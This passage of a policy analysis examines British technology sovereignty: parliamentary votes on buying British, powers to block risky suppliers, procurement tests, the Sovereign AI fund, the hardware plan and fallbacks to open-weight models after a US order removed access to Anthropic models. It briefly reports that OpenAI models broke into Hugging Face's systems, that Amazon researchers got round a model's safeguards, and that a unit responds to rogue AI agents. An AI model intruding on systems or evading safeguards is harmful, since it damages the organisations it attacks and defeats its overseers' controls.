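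The Commons rejected Collins's clause by 255 votes to 77, four days after the US order that took away Fable 5. During the debate, Onwurah had cited the order in answer to anyone who thought foreign interference unlikely.

Baroness Ludford tabled a softer version in the Lords in July. Ministers would have had to prioritise secure British technology only "where appropriate". The clause dropped the aim of preventing over-reliance by building domestic capacity, added a specific concern about hardware and software from hostile states, and required a review at least every three years. These changes would have made the strategy easier to reconcile with trade agreements, but they would also have let a government publish it and keep buying from Amazon much as before.

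*British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government lost two votes in the Lords in October. Peers voted for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. Neither defeat concerned the sovereignty strategy. A similar register had failed in the Commons in June, as did Collins's clause, but UK Parliament figures show that the register won 151 votes, nearly twice as many as the clause. Parliament has been more willing to support measures against hostile states than measures to reduce dependence on a friendly country.

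The Bill is still not law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December.

### The government's rules on risky suppliers

Ministers preferred to keep particular suppliers out, and in August they proposed a power to do so. The Record's *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* reports that the proposed "vendor-related directions" could apply to water, health, energy, transport, data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT.

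The power is modelled on the 2021 law that ministers used to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks, but it allows more secrecy. The government would normally name the organisation that received an order, but it would not have to name the supplier or send the supplier a copy. It could also forbid the recipient to discuss the order. Ministers would report each year on how many orders they had made and in which sectors.

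Baroness Lloyd, the cyber security minister, said the powers would let the government "act before a threat materialises". That is also Boost's aim, but banning a supplier works differently from preferring British ones. When ministers decided in 2020 to remove Huawei, they expected the decision to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Much of the replacement equipment came from Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia. The ban made Britain safer from Huawei but did not give it a British supplier. Under the new rules, British competitors might not learn that a rival had been excluded.

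A minister might be able to use such an order against an American hyperscaler. The government has emphasised suppliers with ties to hostile states but has not said the power is limited to them. Narayan told the February committee that ministers could use the Bill's original national security directions regardless of who was behind the threat. But an order to remove Amazon would cause the disruption it was meant to prevent unless the recipient had years to comply.

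### What "UK-built" should mean

A preference for British technology needs a test that buyers can apply, and ministers have not given them one. Hansard's *Technology Sovereignty*, the record of a debate in March, quotes the Technology Secretary's view that sovereign capability means ensuring Britain "has what it needs to become a global leader in AI". An American company's new data centre in Northumberland could meet that description. Boost's phrase, "UK-built, sovereign technology", could refer to who owns the supplier, whose law governs it, where its machines are or where its components come from.

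The choice can decide who wins. Imagine that an NHS trust wants a company to host its appointments system for five years. It receives four bids and gives each a mark out of 100 for price and quality:

- Amazon's British subsidiary, using data centres in London, scores 88.
- A British-owned reseller, running the system on Microsoft's cloud in Britain, scores 85.
- A French cloud company with its own data centre in London scores 82.
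- A British cloud company, using American-designed chips in its own building in Manchester, scores 79.

The trust then gives the contract to the highest-scoring bidder that passes its test.

| Test | Bidders that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | All four | Amazon |
| The machines are in Britain | All four | Amazon |
| The bidder is British-owned | The reseller and the British cloud company | The reseller |
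| Only British law governs the bidder and the cloud it uses | The British cloud company | The British cloud company |
| The main components are British | None | Nobody |
| The service would survive a US order to stop | The French and British cloud companies | The French company |

A rule based only on British ownership gives the worst result for the trust's security. The reseller may be British-owned, but the appointments system would still stop if Microsoft had to close the account. The rule might therefore create a lot of work for British middlemen without reducing dependence on foreign technology.

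The legal test is closest to Boost's position in December. By using it, the trust gives up nine marks compared with having no preference. The trust would also have to check more than a supplier's head office address, because a British company with American offices and customers may also come under American jurisdiction.

No bidder could pass a strict test for British-made components as long as factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips. A looser test that counted British design might even favour Amazon, because its Graviton processors use designs from Arm, a Cambridge company that is mostly Japanese-owned.

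Under the last test, the trust judges bidders on the danger it is worried about, regardless of whether they are British. A French company wins, which removes the exposure to Washington but adds some to Paris. Amazon could also pass if it paid another company to keep a working standby outside American control and proved each year that the standby could take over. This test is probably the easiest to defend under trade law, because it sets a performance requirement that the trust needs and a foreign bidder can meet.

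### The European Union's graded approach

The European Commission has tried to avoid a single yes-or-no test. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025, has a grade of zero for services wholly under foreign control and four levels above it:

1. EU law applies formally but is hard to enforce, because foreigners control the service.
2. EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends heavily on foreign suppliers.
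3. European companies have real influence over the service, and foreign control is marginal.
4. The service is under complete European control and has no critical foreign dependencies.

The Commission applies these levels separately to eight subjects, including ownership, law, data, daily operations and the supply chain. It first used them in a competition for contracts to provide cloud services to EU institutions, worth up to €180 million over six years. Bidders had to reach a minimum level in each subject and could earn extra marks for exceeding it. The supply chain (where a service's parts come from) counted for 20% of the sovereignty score, and legal jurisdiction (whose courts can give the service orders) counted for 10%.

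On a British version of this scale, the Amazon bid in the NHS example would probably be at level one and the Manchester company at level three, with nobody at level four. The trust could require level three for patient records and accept level one for its public website. That would be consistent with Boost's concession in October that hyperscalers have a place in low-risk work. The trust would also have to explain why a system needed more protection, which a general instruction to buy British would not require.

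The scale's average score can hide a critical dependency, since good marks for data protection would not restore a service that loses its software licence. The minimum levels are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the Commission sets them high enough. Some arrangements are also hard to grade. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence group Thales, runs cloud services on Google's technology. Its French managers can refuse an American request to close an account, but over time they would need Google's updates.

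The contracts are also small, averaging at most €30 million a year, while HM Revenue & Customs alone agreed to pay Amazon about £47 million a year. Europe's example shows that a large public buyer can score bids on sovereignty in a real competition, but it is too small to show what would happen to prices if whole governments did the same.

The framework rewards European Union control, so it treats British suppliers such as Civo as foreign. If Britain and the EU each put their own suppliers first, Civo may gain hospital customers in Britain but lose customers in Germany.

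### The case against a preference

British bids will sometimes cost more, or the preference would not be needed. The public sector spends at least £1 billion a year on cloud services, according to the lower of the published estimates. If half of that moved to British companies that charged 10% more, the extra cost would be £50 million a year, plus the one-off expense of moving. If the move would prevent £5 billion of damage in a foreign cut-off, and the chance of a cut-off were one in a hundred each year, the expected saving would also be £50 million a year. At one in a thousand, it would be only £5 million. Apart from the spending estimate, these figures rest on invented assumptions, but they show how the two sides can agree about British dependence and still disagree about the policy because they judge the risk of a cut-off differently.

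Supporters reply that the comparison starts too late. Collins told the Commons that the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, had found that cost was often the priority, and she asked what else the country lost through that approach. Lock-in is one such loss, so a buyer should count the expense of leaving a supplier before signing, but it should do this for every bid, including Civo's.

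Quality is harder to compare. The hyperscalers can spread the cost of security engineers over millions of customers. Martin reports that Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, told a Lords committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". Much of that weakness is in public bodies' own old systems. Changing supplier would not fix those, and a hurried move could make them worse. But Collins's point about exports suggests that some British technology is good enough for demanding customers abroad. Its suppliers may just need a first large order at home, which a preference would provide.

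Britain would also put those exports at risk. If it discriminated against American suppliers, the United States could bring a trade dispute or restrict British companies' access to American public contracts. In *£2bn for UK tech, so why is public money still going to US cloud giants?*, an article for City AM, Boost rejects the charge of protectionism. He says other European countries are building local capacity to secure their supply chains and protect data, and that sovereignty "isn't about putting up barriers". But an American company that lost a contract because of its nationality would care little about his motives. His reply is stronger if the policy is narrow, because other governments would have less reason to object to a rule for military and emergency systems than to one for every council website.

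A preference for British suppliers could also leave Britain with fewer choices in an emergency. If several hospitals moved to one small British provider and criminals hacked it, those hospitals would all lose their systems at once, and other British companies might not have room for them. Onwurah pointed out in June that the current arrangement has the same fault, citing an Amazon outage the previous October. Replacing one dominant supplier with another does not fix this. A hospital is safer with two suppliers that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and one of them can be American.

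The University of Surrey summary of Woodward and Rogoyski's paper suggests writing the risk of losing frontier AI into procurement terms, and a buyer could do the same for cloud services. The NHS trust might require an up-to-date copy of its appointments system, held by a company outside the main supplier's jurisdiction, and a yearly test that the copy could take over within two days. British cloud companies would suit that work, even if they were too small to run the whole service. The trust would pay for some capacity it hoped never to use, and Boost would get less than he wants because Amazon could keep the main contract.

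## What public investment in British AI can buy

A preference for British technology works only where a British company sells something suitable. Several British companies could host a hospital's appointments system, but none yet sells AI chips on Nvidia's scale or offers a general-purpose frontier model. Since April 2026 the government has been spending public money to close these gaps, through an investment fund for young AI companies and a plan for AI hardware.

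### What the government means by sovereignty

Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, explained the aim that month in a speech to a defence research institute, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026). She said AI sovereignty for Britain is about "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities". She said that rather than act alone, Britain would keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment, and would work more closely with other "middle power" nations.

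Boost also objects to overreliance and accepts some role for hyperscalers, so its position is closer to Kendall's than their slogans suggest. They differ over what would make the country safer. Boost calls for British companies to run the important systems, out of reach of foreign governments. Kendall wants Britain to gain leverage by becoming "an indispensable partner" in some part of the technology, so that other countries have more to lose by cutting it off.

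Cambridge-based Arm offers a rough test of that idea. Nearly every smartphone and a growing number of AI servers use its processor designs, yet Britain lost access to Anthropic's two models in June along with everyone else. Leverage discourages a deliberate cut-off but does little against an accidental one. Leverage might have helped Britain get an early exemption, but Arm has foreign owners and large American customers, and ministers could hardly have threatened to withhold its designs over a weekend.

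### The fund for young companies

The Sovereign AI Unit opened on 16 April with £500 million. It works like a venture capital fund, buying shares in young companies. The venture capitalist James Wise chairs it. An investment committee chooses the companies without political interference, according to Kendall's launch speech, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026).

The fund offers between £1 million and £10 million on market terms, according to its website, *Sovereign AI*. Companies can also get free time on public supercomputers and visa decisions within a working day. The unit has sometimes taken a right of first refusal, which is an option to invest when the company next raises money. A separate grants scheme pays for datasets and automated laboratories. It could provide a total of £160 million over four years, subject to approval, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI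 Strategic Assets Grants Programme*.

Some press reports count the money twice. Computer Weekly's *Kill switch and catch-up* (2026) lists the £500 million unit and then "a separate £500m sovereign AI fund" that makes investments of £1 million to £10 million. But that is the unit's own investment range, and Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* (2026) had correctly described a single fund in April.

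The companies the sovereign fund has backed differ widely in how they affect Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Callosum, the first, helps AI models run across several kinds of chip, which could make customers less dependent on Nvidia. OLIX and Fractile are designing new AI chips. Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, is working on AI that learns from experience, and Agon builds simulated battlefields for training autonomous defence systems. But Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) also lists Isomorphic Labs, a London drug design company founded by Google's parent, Alphabet. That investment may help medicine, but it does not make Britain less reliant on American technology companies.

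The fund has little power to keep its successful companies British. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the law firm Travers Smith, points out that the fund uses incentives and does not require companies to stay in the country. Its stakes can also be tiny. In November it joined a funding round for Fractile worth more than £500 million, as large as the fund's entire original budget. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts Fractile's value at over £5 billion. The government does not publish the size of each investment, but the usual limit of £10 million would buy less than 0.2% of the company. A 2021 law lets ministers block some foreign takeovers on national security grounds, which gives much better protection than a shareholding of that size.

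For a company that trains its own models, the free computing may matter more than the cash. Each startup can have up to a million GPU hours, each equal to one hour's use of one AI processor. A million GPU hours would occupy all 5,448 Nvidia processors in Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer, for about eight days. That is enough for serious research, but Meta used about 31 million GPU hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the most advanced models have improved considerably since then.

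Demand far exceeds what the network can supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million hours in total. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to provide those hours if it did nothing else. The government responded in June by doubling the computing time it sets aside for the fund's companies.

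### The hardware plan

Kendall published the second programme on 8 June, four days before the US order against Anthropic. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promises "over £1.1 billion of targeted public and private investment". The main items add up to that figure:

- £750 million for a national AI supercomputer
- up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a venture fund
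- £120 million to develop and test new AI hardware
- £80 million for skills
- £18 million for research into hardware security

Some of this money was not new. The government had already announced £100 million of the chip purchases as part of the supercomputer budget, and only £45 million of the skills money was new, according to its *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

The supercomputer is due in 2030 and will join Isambard-AI in a public network for researchers, startups and public services. Edinburgh is to get another £750 million machine, mainly for simulations such as climate modelling, but its budget is separate from the £1.1 billion plan.

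More than half the AI supercomputer's budget, £400 million, is for specialised chips. The first £150 million is an advance market commitment, in which the government sets a technical specification and makes a binding promise to buy products that meet it before anyone has finished developing them. A startup can then show investors that it has a customer waiting. DSIT planned to award this money in summer 2026 and to spend the other £250 million as the technology matures.

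This is the closest the programme comes to Boost's procurement policy, but it favours new designs, whoever makes them. The government wants British chips in the machine and thinks British firms are well placed to compete. It has not reserved the money for them, so an American startup with a faster chip could win. Reserving it would have conflicted with the trade rules on public contracts.

The £120 million hardware programme supports products at an earlier stage, giving British-based companies grants and help with prototypes so they can find out whether a design works before spending much more on it. At least £20 million will expand the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies can test hardware on real AI tasks. (Inference means running a trained model.) One early result is a system from the London company Oriole Networks that uses light to carry data between chips. Oriole is developing it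 with AMD, an American chip designer. This collaboration fits Kendall's idea of a useful partner better than Boost's idea of independence.

An American firm, the Silicon Valley investor Playground Global, will also run the new venture fund. It is to open a British office, its first outside the US, and invest in UK hardware companies.

### What the new government kept and added

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July and abolished DSIT within days. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, where a new AI Taskforce reports to the centre of government. Science and support for growing companies went to an enlarged business department. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office and the business department now share oversight of the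 Sovereign AI Fund, and that Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the break-up of DSIT "a big mistake".

The fund still announced its investment in OLIX on 30 July, eight days after the reorganisation, and its investments in Fractile and Agon in November. Kanishka Narayan stayed on as AI minister, with a new right to attend cabinet. But it is unclear whether anyone is responsible for the whole problem. Lord Holmes, in *Digital and Technology Policy*, told the Lords that the changes had separated AI sovereignty from digital infrastructure. His concern was reasonable, since a hospital needs both a model and somewhere to run it.

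In late October, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced the new government's main addition, a package that the business group CBI (2026) called the "AI resilience and security plan". By the time of the Budget it exceeded £700 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) from the technology trade body techUK. At least £415 million of that was for security, including £165 million for defences against biological threats, £130 million for two cyber security projects and £120 million for the AI Security Institute.

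Some of the Budget money addresses the half of Boost's problem that his later articles left out. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit could help find a dangerous system, but funding alone does not give ministers the legal power to shut one down.

Sovereign AI received another £140 million. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) describes all of it as backing for the fund, but techUK divides it into £60 million for investment and £80 million for buying research and development from British companies. The fund's website now lists its size as more than £600 million. That figure seems to include the purchasing money, because adding only £60 million to the original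 £500 million would make £560 million.

Boost welcomed the extra investment but told ITPro, in *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), that the government's plans would go wrong if its "procurement bravery fails to match its rhetorical ambition". Judged by the sums alone, his complaint is reasonable. The £80 million for research purchases is spread over an unstated period and is less than two years of payments under the tax authority's contract with Amazon.

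The package also adds some dependence on foreign technology. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that a new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Boost has criticised cloud companies for drawing in customers with free credits, and these credits could have the same effect on the lab. The lab may well need the best models, wherever they come from. But HM Treasury also promised that support for British firms would ensure Britain "isn't reliant on technologies developed elsewhere", which is much more than Kendall claimed and more than this package could achieve.

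### The sums beside American spending

The original £500 million was worth about $675 million. Developers rarely publish what their models cost, but in 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the industry, projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. On that projection, the whole fund would not pay for one such run, and a developer also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and the next model. Anthropic's funding round in May raised almost a hundred times as much as the fund's original budget.

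The gap with the hyperscalers is even wider. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected capital spending of about $200 billion that year. Britain's hardware plan totals £1.1 billion, and its largest item will take until 2030 to deliver. At its forecast rate, Amazon spends the equivalent of that total in less than three days, although some of the money goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

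Travers Smith calls the British fund "not transformative on its own" and compares it with the European Union's planned €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which would invest €100 million or more at a time. A British company that needed more than £10 million would have to find other investors. Fractile raised money from others, including Alphabet's CapitalG.

These comparisons show that the state cannot fund a rival to Amazon or a British frontier model on this budget, and Woodward and Rogoyski also think that aim is unrealistic. The comparisons matter less in chip design, where a young company needs hundreds of millions of pounds rather than hundreds of billions. Fractile, for example, raised £165 million in May, so a £150 million order for new chips could make a real difference to a company of that size.

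### Which dependencies the money reduces

Each programme works on a different layer of technology, and none of them covers a whole service from chip to hospital screen.

| Programme | Dependence it could reduce | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in chip companies, and the £120 million hardware programme | Nvidia's dominance in chip design | Factories in Taiwan and American design software |
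| Investment in AI developers | Reliance on a few American models | Imported chips, and probably rented cloud services |
| Free supercomputer time | Startups' need to rent computing for research | Imported chips, and commercial hosting once a product is on sale |
| The 2030 supercomputer | Reliance on foreign-owned computing for research and some public work | Most everyday cloud services and office software |
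| Skills funding | Shortage of British chip designers | Foreign manufacturing |
| October security package | Weak defences and limited knowledge of AI risks | American models, which the biosecurity lab will use |

Britain could design its own AI chips and still depend on other countries to make them. If Fractile's chip succeeded and British data centres bought it instead of Nvidia's, Britain would have more influence over the design and keep more of the profit. But DSIT acknowledges that the most advanced manufacturing is concentrated abroad, and plans to secure access to foreign factories through partnerships. US export rules can apply to chips that a foreign factory makes with American software or machinery, so an American order might stop deliveries of a British-designed chip.

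Computing capacity is more useful in a cut-off, because Britain would own the machine and a foreign supplier could not shut it off by closing an account. In *UK Sovereign AI*, the University of Bristol, which hosts Isambard-AI, made the loss of Fable 5 its main argument for such investment. But another supercomputer there could not have restored access to the model. At most, it could have run an open-weight model instead, if users had prepared one and the machine had enough spare capacity for them.

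The programmes do almost nothing about Microsoft's office software and login systems, and only slightly more about the cloud. DSIT promises that a multibillion-pound National Cloud Infrastructure Programme will give British hardware companies a way into government cloud services. But a hyperscaler could install British chips in its own data centres and keep the contract, which would help British chip designers such as Fractile more than British cloud providers such as Civo.

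### Whether Britain needs every layer

Kendall is optimistic because she thinks the chip market is changing. As companies spend more on running models and less on training them, they have reason to buy specialised chips, which gives newcomers a chance against Nvidia. She said in April that the AI chip market would reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s, and that a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue.

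Private investors' interest in Fractile and OLIX suggests the opportunity is real, but the 5% figure is more of a hope than a forecast. Kendall's $50 billion is over twelve times Arm's annual revenue of about $4 billion. It is also about £37 billion, more than twice what the entire British semiconductor sector is likely to earn in 2030 even if growth is high, according to a study the UK government published alongside the hardware plan. The study projects about £14 billion, or £17 billion with high growth, and includes companies unrelated to AI. Training is also a constraint, since DSIT expects the sector to be short of 10,400 workers by 2030.

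Earlier cases such as South Korea and Taiwan suggest that a country can catch up, though by rougher methods than Britain is using. Computer Weekly identifies three conditions from these cases: funding on the scale of the competition, a protected home market and a willingness to copy. Britain's funding is small, its trade agreements limit protection, and its chip companies are betting on new designs. Boost's procurement preference would protect the home market a little. The comparison is less discouraging if Britain wants only a few strong companies in a new market, because there is less to copy and not every part of the market has an established leader.

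Lord Holmes disputes the need to go further. He argues that no country, including the United States and China, controls every layer of its technology, and that doing so is "not doable and it is not necessary". Kendall also rejected self-sufficiency, and Boost, whose own company depends on Nvidia, is not quite at odds with him either. Holmes wants ministers to choose a definition of sovereignty, keep to it and decide which dependencies they will tolerate. This would be harder than it sounds, because ministers would have to admit that some services could fail if an ally withdrew.

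*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam, concluded a few months before the fund opened that Britain's approach did "not yet" preserve its ability to make strategic choices about AI. The government has since funded chip design and public computing. Its spending implies that it will tolerate relying on foreign factories, foreign frontier models and American office software for years, but it has not published its reasoning or said how essential services would cope without them.

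Sharing the work with allies would make the money go further. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) favours "sovereignty by coalition" over "hopeless attempts at autarky" (self-sufficiency), and notes that other countries have reused the code behind the British government's website. Software is the easiest thing to share, because each country can keep a working copy if the partnership ends. A jointly owned chip factory or supercomputer would be in one country, and the other partners would have to trust that country's government to let them keep using it.

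## Securing access to foreign models instead of replacing them

Public money on the present scale will not give Britain a rival to the best American models, so British organisations will keep using foreign ones. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this in their Surrey paper of August 2026 and ask how a country that depends on foreign models could cope with losing them. Boost would protect Britain by changing its suppliers, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski would mostly keep the suppliers and prepare for a cut-off so that it did less damage. They also address a narrower subject than he does, frontier models and cyber defence, and say little about email, logins or cloud storage.

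### The reasoning of the Surrey paper

Cost is the clearest reason not to build a British frontier model. A typical cluster for frontier work in 2026 has about 100,000 AI processors, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. By comparison, the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. A British developer would also need the leading laboratories' experience, which money alone cannot buy.

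However, better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined country can always build something like last year's model. Woodward and Rogoyski think a model that trails the frontier would be good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code. But they call it "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something newer.

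They make five recommendations:

1. Treat access to frontier models as a strategic dependency. Governments should record the risk of losing it, and organisations should have at least two suppliers and an open-weight fallback that they test regularly.
2. Negotiate continued access between governments.
3. Buy the kinds of sovereignty that a medium-sized country can afford, such as computing capacity at home to run models and experts who can test them.
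4. Keep spending on basic cyber security.
5. Train people in AI and give them reasons to stay.

They estimate that enough computing power to run models for government and essential services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This is their own rough figure, but even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be less than the price of one training cluster.

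Woodward and Rogoyski would prefer the two suppliers to come from different "producer" countries, which in practice means the United States and China. This advice is hard to follow for sensitive work. A British hospital, for example, could hardly send patient records to an online service in China. It could run a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines, but they already recommend that as the fallback, so both main suppliers would probably be American.

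The University of Surrey's summary of the paper puts "deploying frontier AI locally" first among protections against a "foreign kill switch". The paper itself more cautiously recommends running "open-weight or licensed models" in the UK, and does not explain how Britain would persuade an American developer to license its best model.

### Running a foreign model on British hardware

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that runs them. An American developer normally keeps the file on machines it controls and sells access over the internet. If the NHS used a frontier model to look for security flaws in its software and wanted to keep using the model despite an order like the one in June, it would need a copy of the file in Britain, machines to run it and an operator outside American control.

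Renting the model from an American cloud company's data centre in Slough would not be enough to secure access. The June order bound the developer, and customers on the big cloud platforms lost access too.

A sealed copy would give the NHS more protection. The developer would encrypt the parameters so that only approved processors in a British-run data centre could use them. Staff could put questions to the model but could not copy it. This is technically possible, and Google already sells Gemini models that customers can run in their own buildings without an internet connection. But if the software needed regular permission from the developer to keep running, an American order to withhold that permission could still stop the model. The NHS would have to insist on a licence that did not expire and software that never had to contact the developer.

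A disconnected British copy would still depend on the developer for updates. When Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter within weeks. A British copy would have kept the old safeguards until Anthropic delivered the new filter, and the US government could have forbidden the delivery. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the June order covered re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports, so Anthropic would probably have needed a licence to supply a second British site too. Without updates, the first copy would have kept working but slowly become outdated.

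Local hosting reduces the US government's control over daily use of a model but leaves it with strong control over delivery. Sending a file of parameters abroad looks much more like an ordinary export than answering questions over the internet does. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control, with easier terms for 18 close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main requirements took effect, but the law it was based on remains in force.

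A developer also has its own reasons to refuse. The parameters are its most valuable product, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying for its development. Governments increasingly treat parameters as national security assets, as an article in Lawfare points out, so American officials might object even if the company were willing. Safety is another reason. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring users and banning those who misuse a model both require control over access to it. AISI is writing about published models, but a developer would lose much of the same control over a disconnected copy.

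Britain could meet some of these objections by keeping the copy at one or two very secure sites, limiting who could use it and letting the developer inspect the security. A developer might accept this arrangement for an intelligence agency, but would be much less likely to accept it for 200 hospitals. A few sites would also be easier to attack. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that large AI data centres sit at fixed, known addresses, where an adversary can find and disable them.

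### Open-weight models as a fallback

Developers of open-weight models have already published the parameters, so nobody needs to persuade them to hand the models over. Once a British organisation has downloaded the parameters, neither the developer nor its government can take them back. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing a copy in Britain and owning enough computing power to run the model, since a foreign government can close a download site or hosting service as easily as it can close an account.

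The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match the scores of the best closed models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Mozilla, a software non-profit, estimated the gap at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of task that models can complete.

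These figures overstate the quality of the fallback that most organisations could afford. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3, an earlier version, has at least 64 AI processors. On that basis, Isambard-AI could run about 85 copies if it did nothing else, each serving many users. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top one on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. A national computing service could provide a strong fallback, but a hospital with one server would have a much weaker one.

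The gap also matters more in cyber security. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then reported on a joint test by Britain and the United States, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on 20 flaws on average. Defenders need some of the same skills to find flaws before attackers do, so a hospital that fell back on Kimi K3 would have missed flaws that a criminal with a better model could find.

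A weaker model can still be useful in an emergency. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face used open-weight models in July while fighting off the OpenAI models that had broken into its systems.

The United States could put pressure on this fallback too, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski cite July reports that the US government was considering restricting them. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta defended open-weight models in a public statement, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on the other side. If the US government asked its allies to avoid Chinese models, Britain might agree in order to keep its access to American ones. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its work with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

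By Raschka's figures, Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the leaders, so if it were the best substitute, Britain's fallback would be about 84 days further behind. Office staff would probably not notice, but a team hunting for new vulnerabilities might. The University of Surrey also warns that Britain's main supply and its fallback would then be under the same government's control. That is true of future releases, but the US government could not delete a copy of Ergo held in a British data centre. The greater danger is that American developers would stop publishing new versions, or that the US government would prevent them from doing so.

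China could also withhold its next generation of models, and buyers have to check downloaded models for hidden faults. Woodward and Rogoyski mention one domestic alternative, an open-weight model that a group of British firms is training on Isambard-AI for release in late 2026. This would be a safer source of updates, though the model would probably be less capable.

The fallback would work only if users could switch to it quickly. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest article for the British defence research institute RUSI, proposes a British-controlled platform that can use several models. The platform would send ordinary work to the best commercial model and secret code to one running locally, and move everything to the local model if the commercial one became unavailable. Because both models would be in regular use, officials could compare their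 results and see which kinds of flaw the local model was missing.

### What an access guarantee could promise

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical". No amount of local computing capacity gives Britain a right to the next American model, so they want governments to agree terms like those that protect supplies of energy and military equipment. Under those terms, the United States would publish its grounds for restricting a model, consult Britain beforehand, exempt allies where possible and provide a remedy if it broke the agreement.

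A promise of consultation might have helped in June. The Social Cyber Institute points out that Washington acted without consulting its Five Eyes intelligence partners, including Britain, or its NATO allies. But official assurances can be unreliable, since a presidential order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing only weeks earlier. A treaty would be harder to set aside than an order, but a future president could probably still invoke national security to do so.

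Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that because the June order hit allies only as a side effect of domestic policy, negotiators who treat the next one as a message to Britain may misread it. This is a good argument against relying on goodwill in a crisis, but it favours an exemption written in advance, which would apply even if nobody in Washington was thinking about Britain.

The exemption would also work only if developers could identify British users, as Anthropic would have had to do in June. The two governments would need to agree a list of British hospitals, utilities and agencies, and the developers would have to give them separate, verified accounts. This would protect essential services but leave out most British businesses.

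A guarantee between governments would not bind a developer that chose to withdraw. Britain has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Nvidia, but they are non-binding, and ai@cam warns that Britain has few ways to enforce them. A British buyer could at least ask for a notice period in its contract.

The US government would also want something in return. Until Britain becomes the indispensable partner that Kendall described, it could offer AISI's testing and its intelligence cooperation, but withholding either would harm Britain too. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, which suggests that allies do not fully trust promises of access. An access guarantee is worth seeking because it could cost little, but Britain would still need a fallback.

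### Recording the risk

The National Risk Register is the government's public list of emergencies that could seriously harm the country. The Surrey paper recommends that governments add the loss of frontier models to such registers. In April, seven weeks before the June order, the four MPs who asked for the government's secret analysis of chronic risks also made a broader demand in the same letter. The Green MP Siân Berry signed it with MPs from Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Plaid Cymru.

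The letter (Berry, 2026) points out that the register covers cyber attacks by foreign states but not a foreign government using its own laws to make a supplier stop or interfere with a service. The government treats dependence on these suppliers as a "chronic", or long-term, risk. Berry and her colleagues argue that a foreign order is an "acute" risk because it could come suddenly. They asked the government to add such orders to the register as an acute risk and to lead a national debate on digital dependence.

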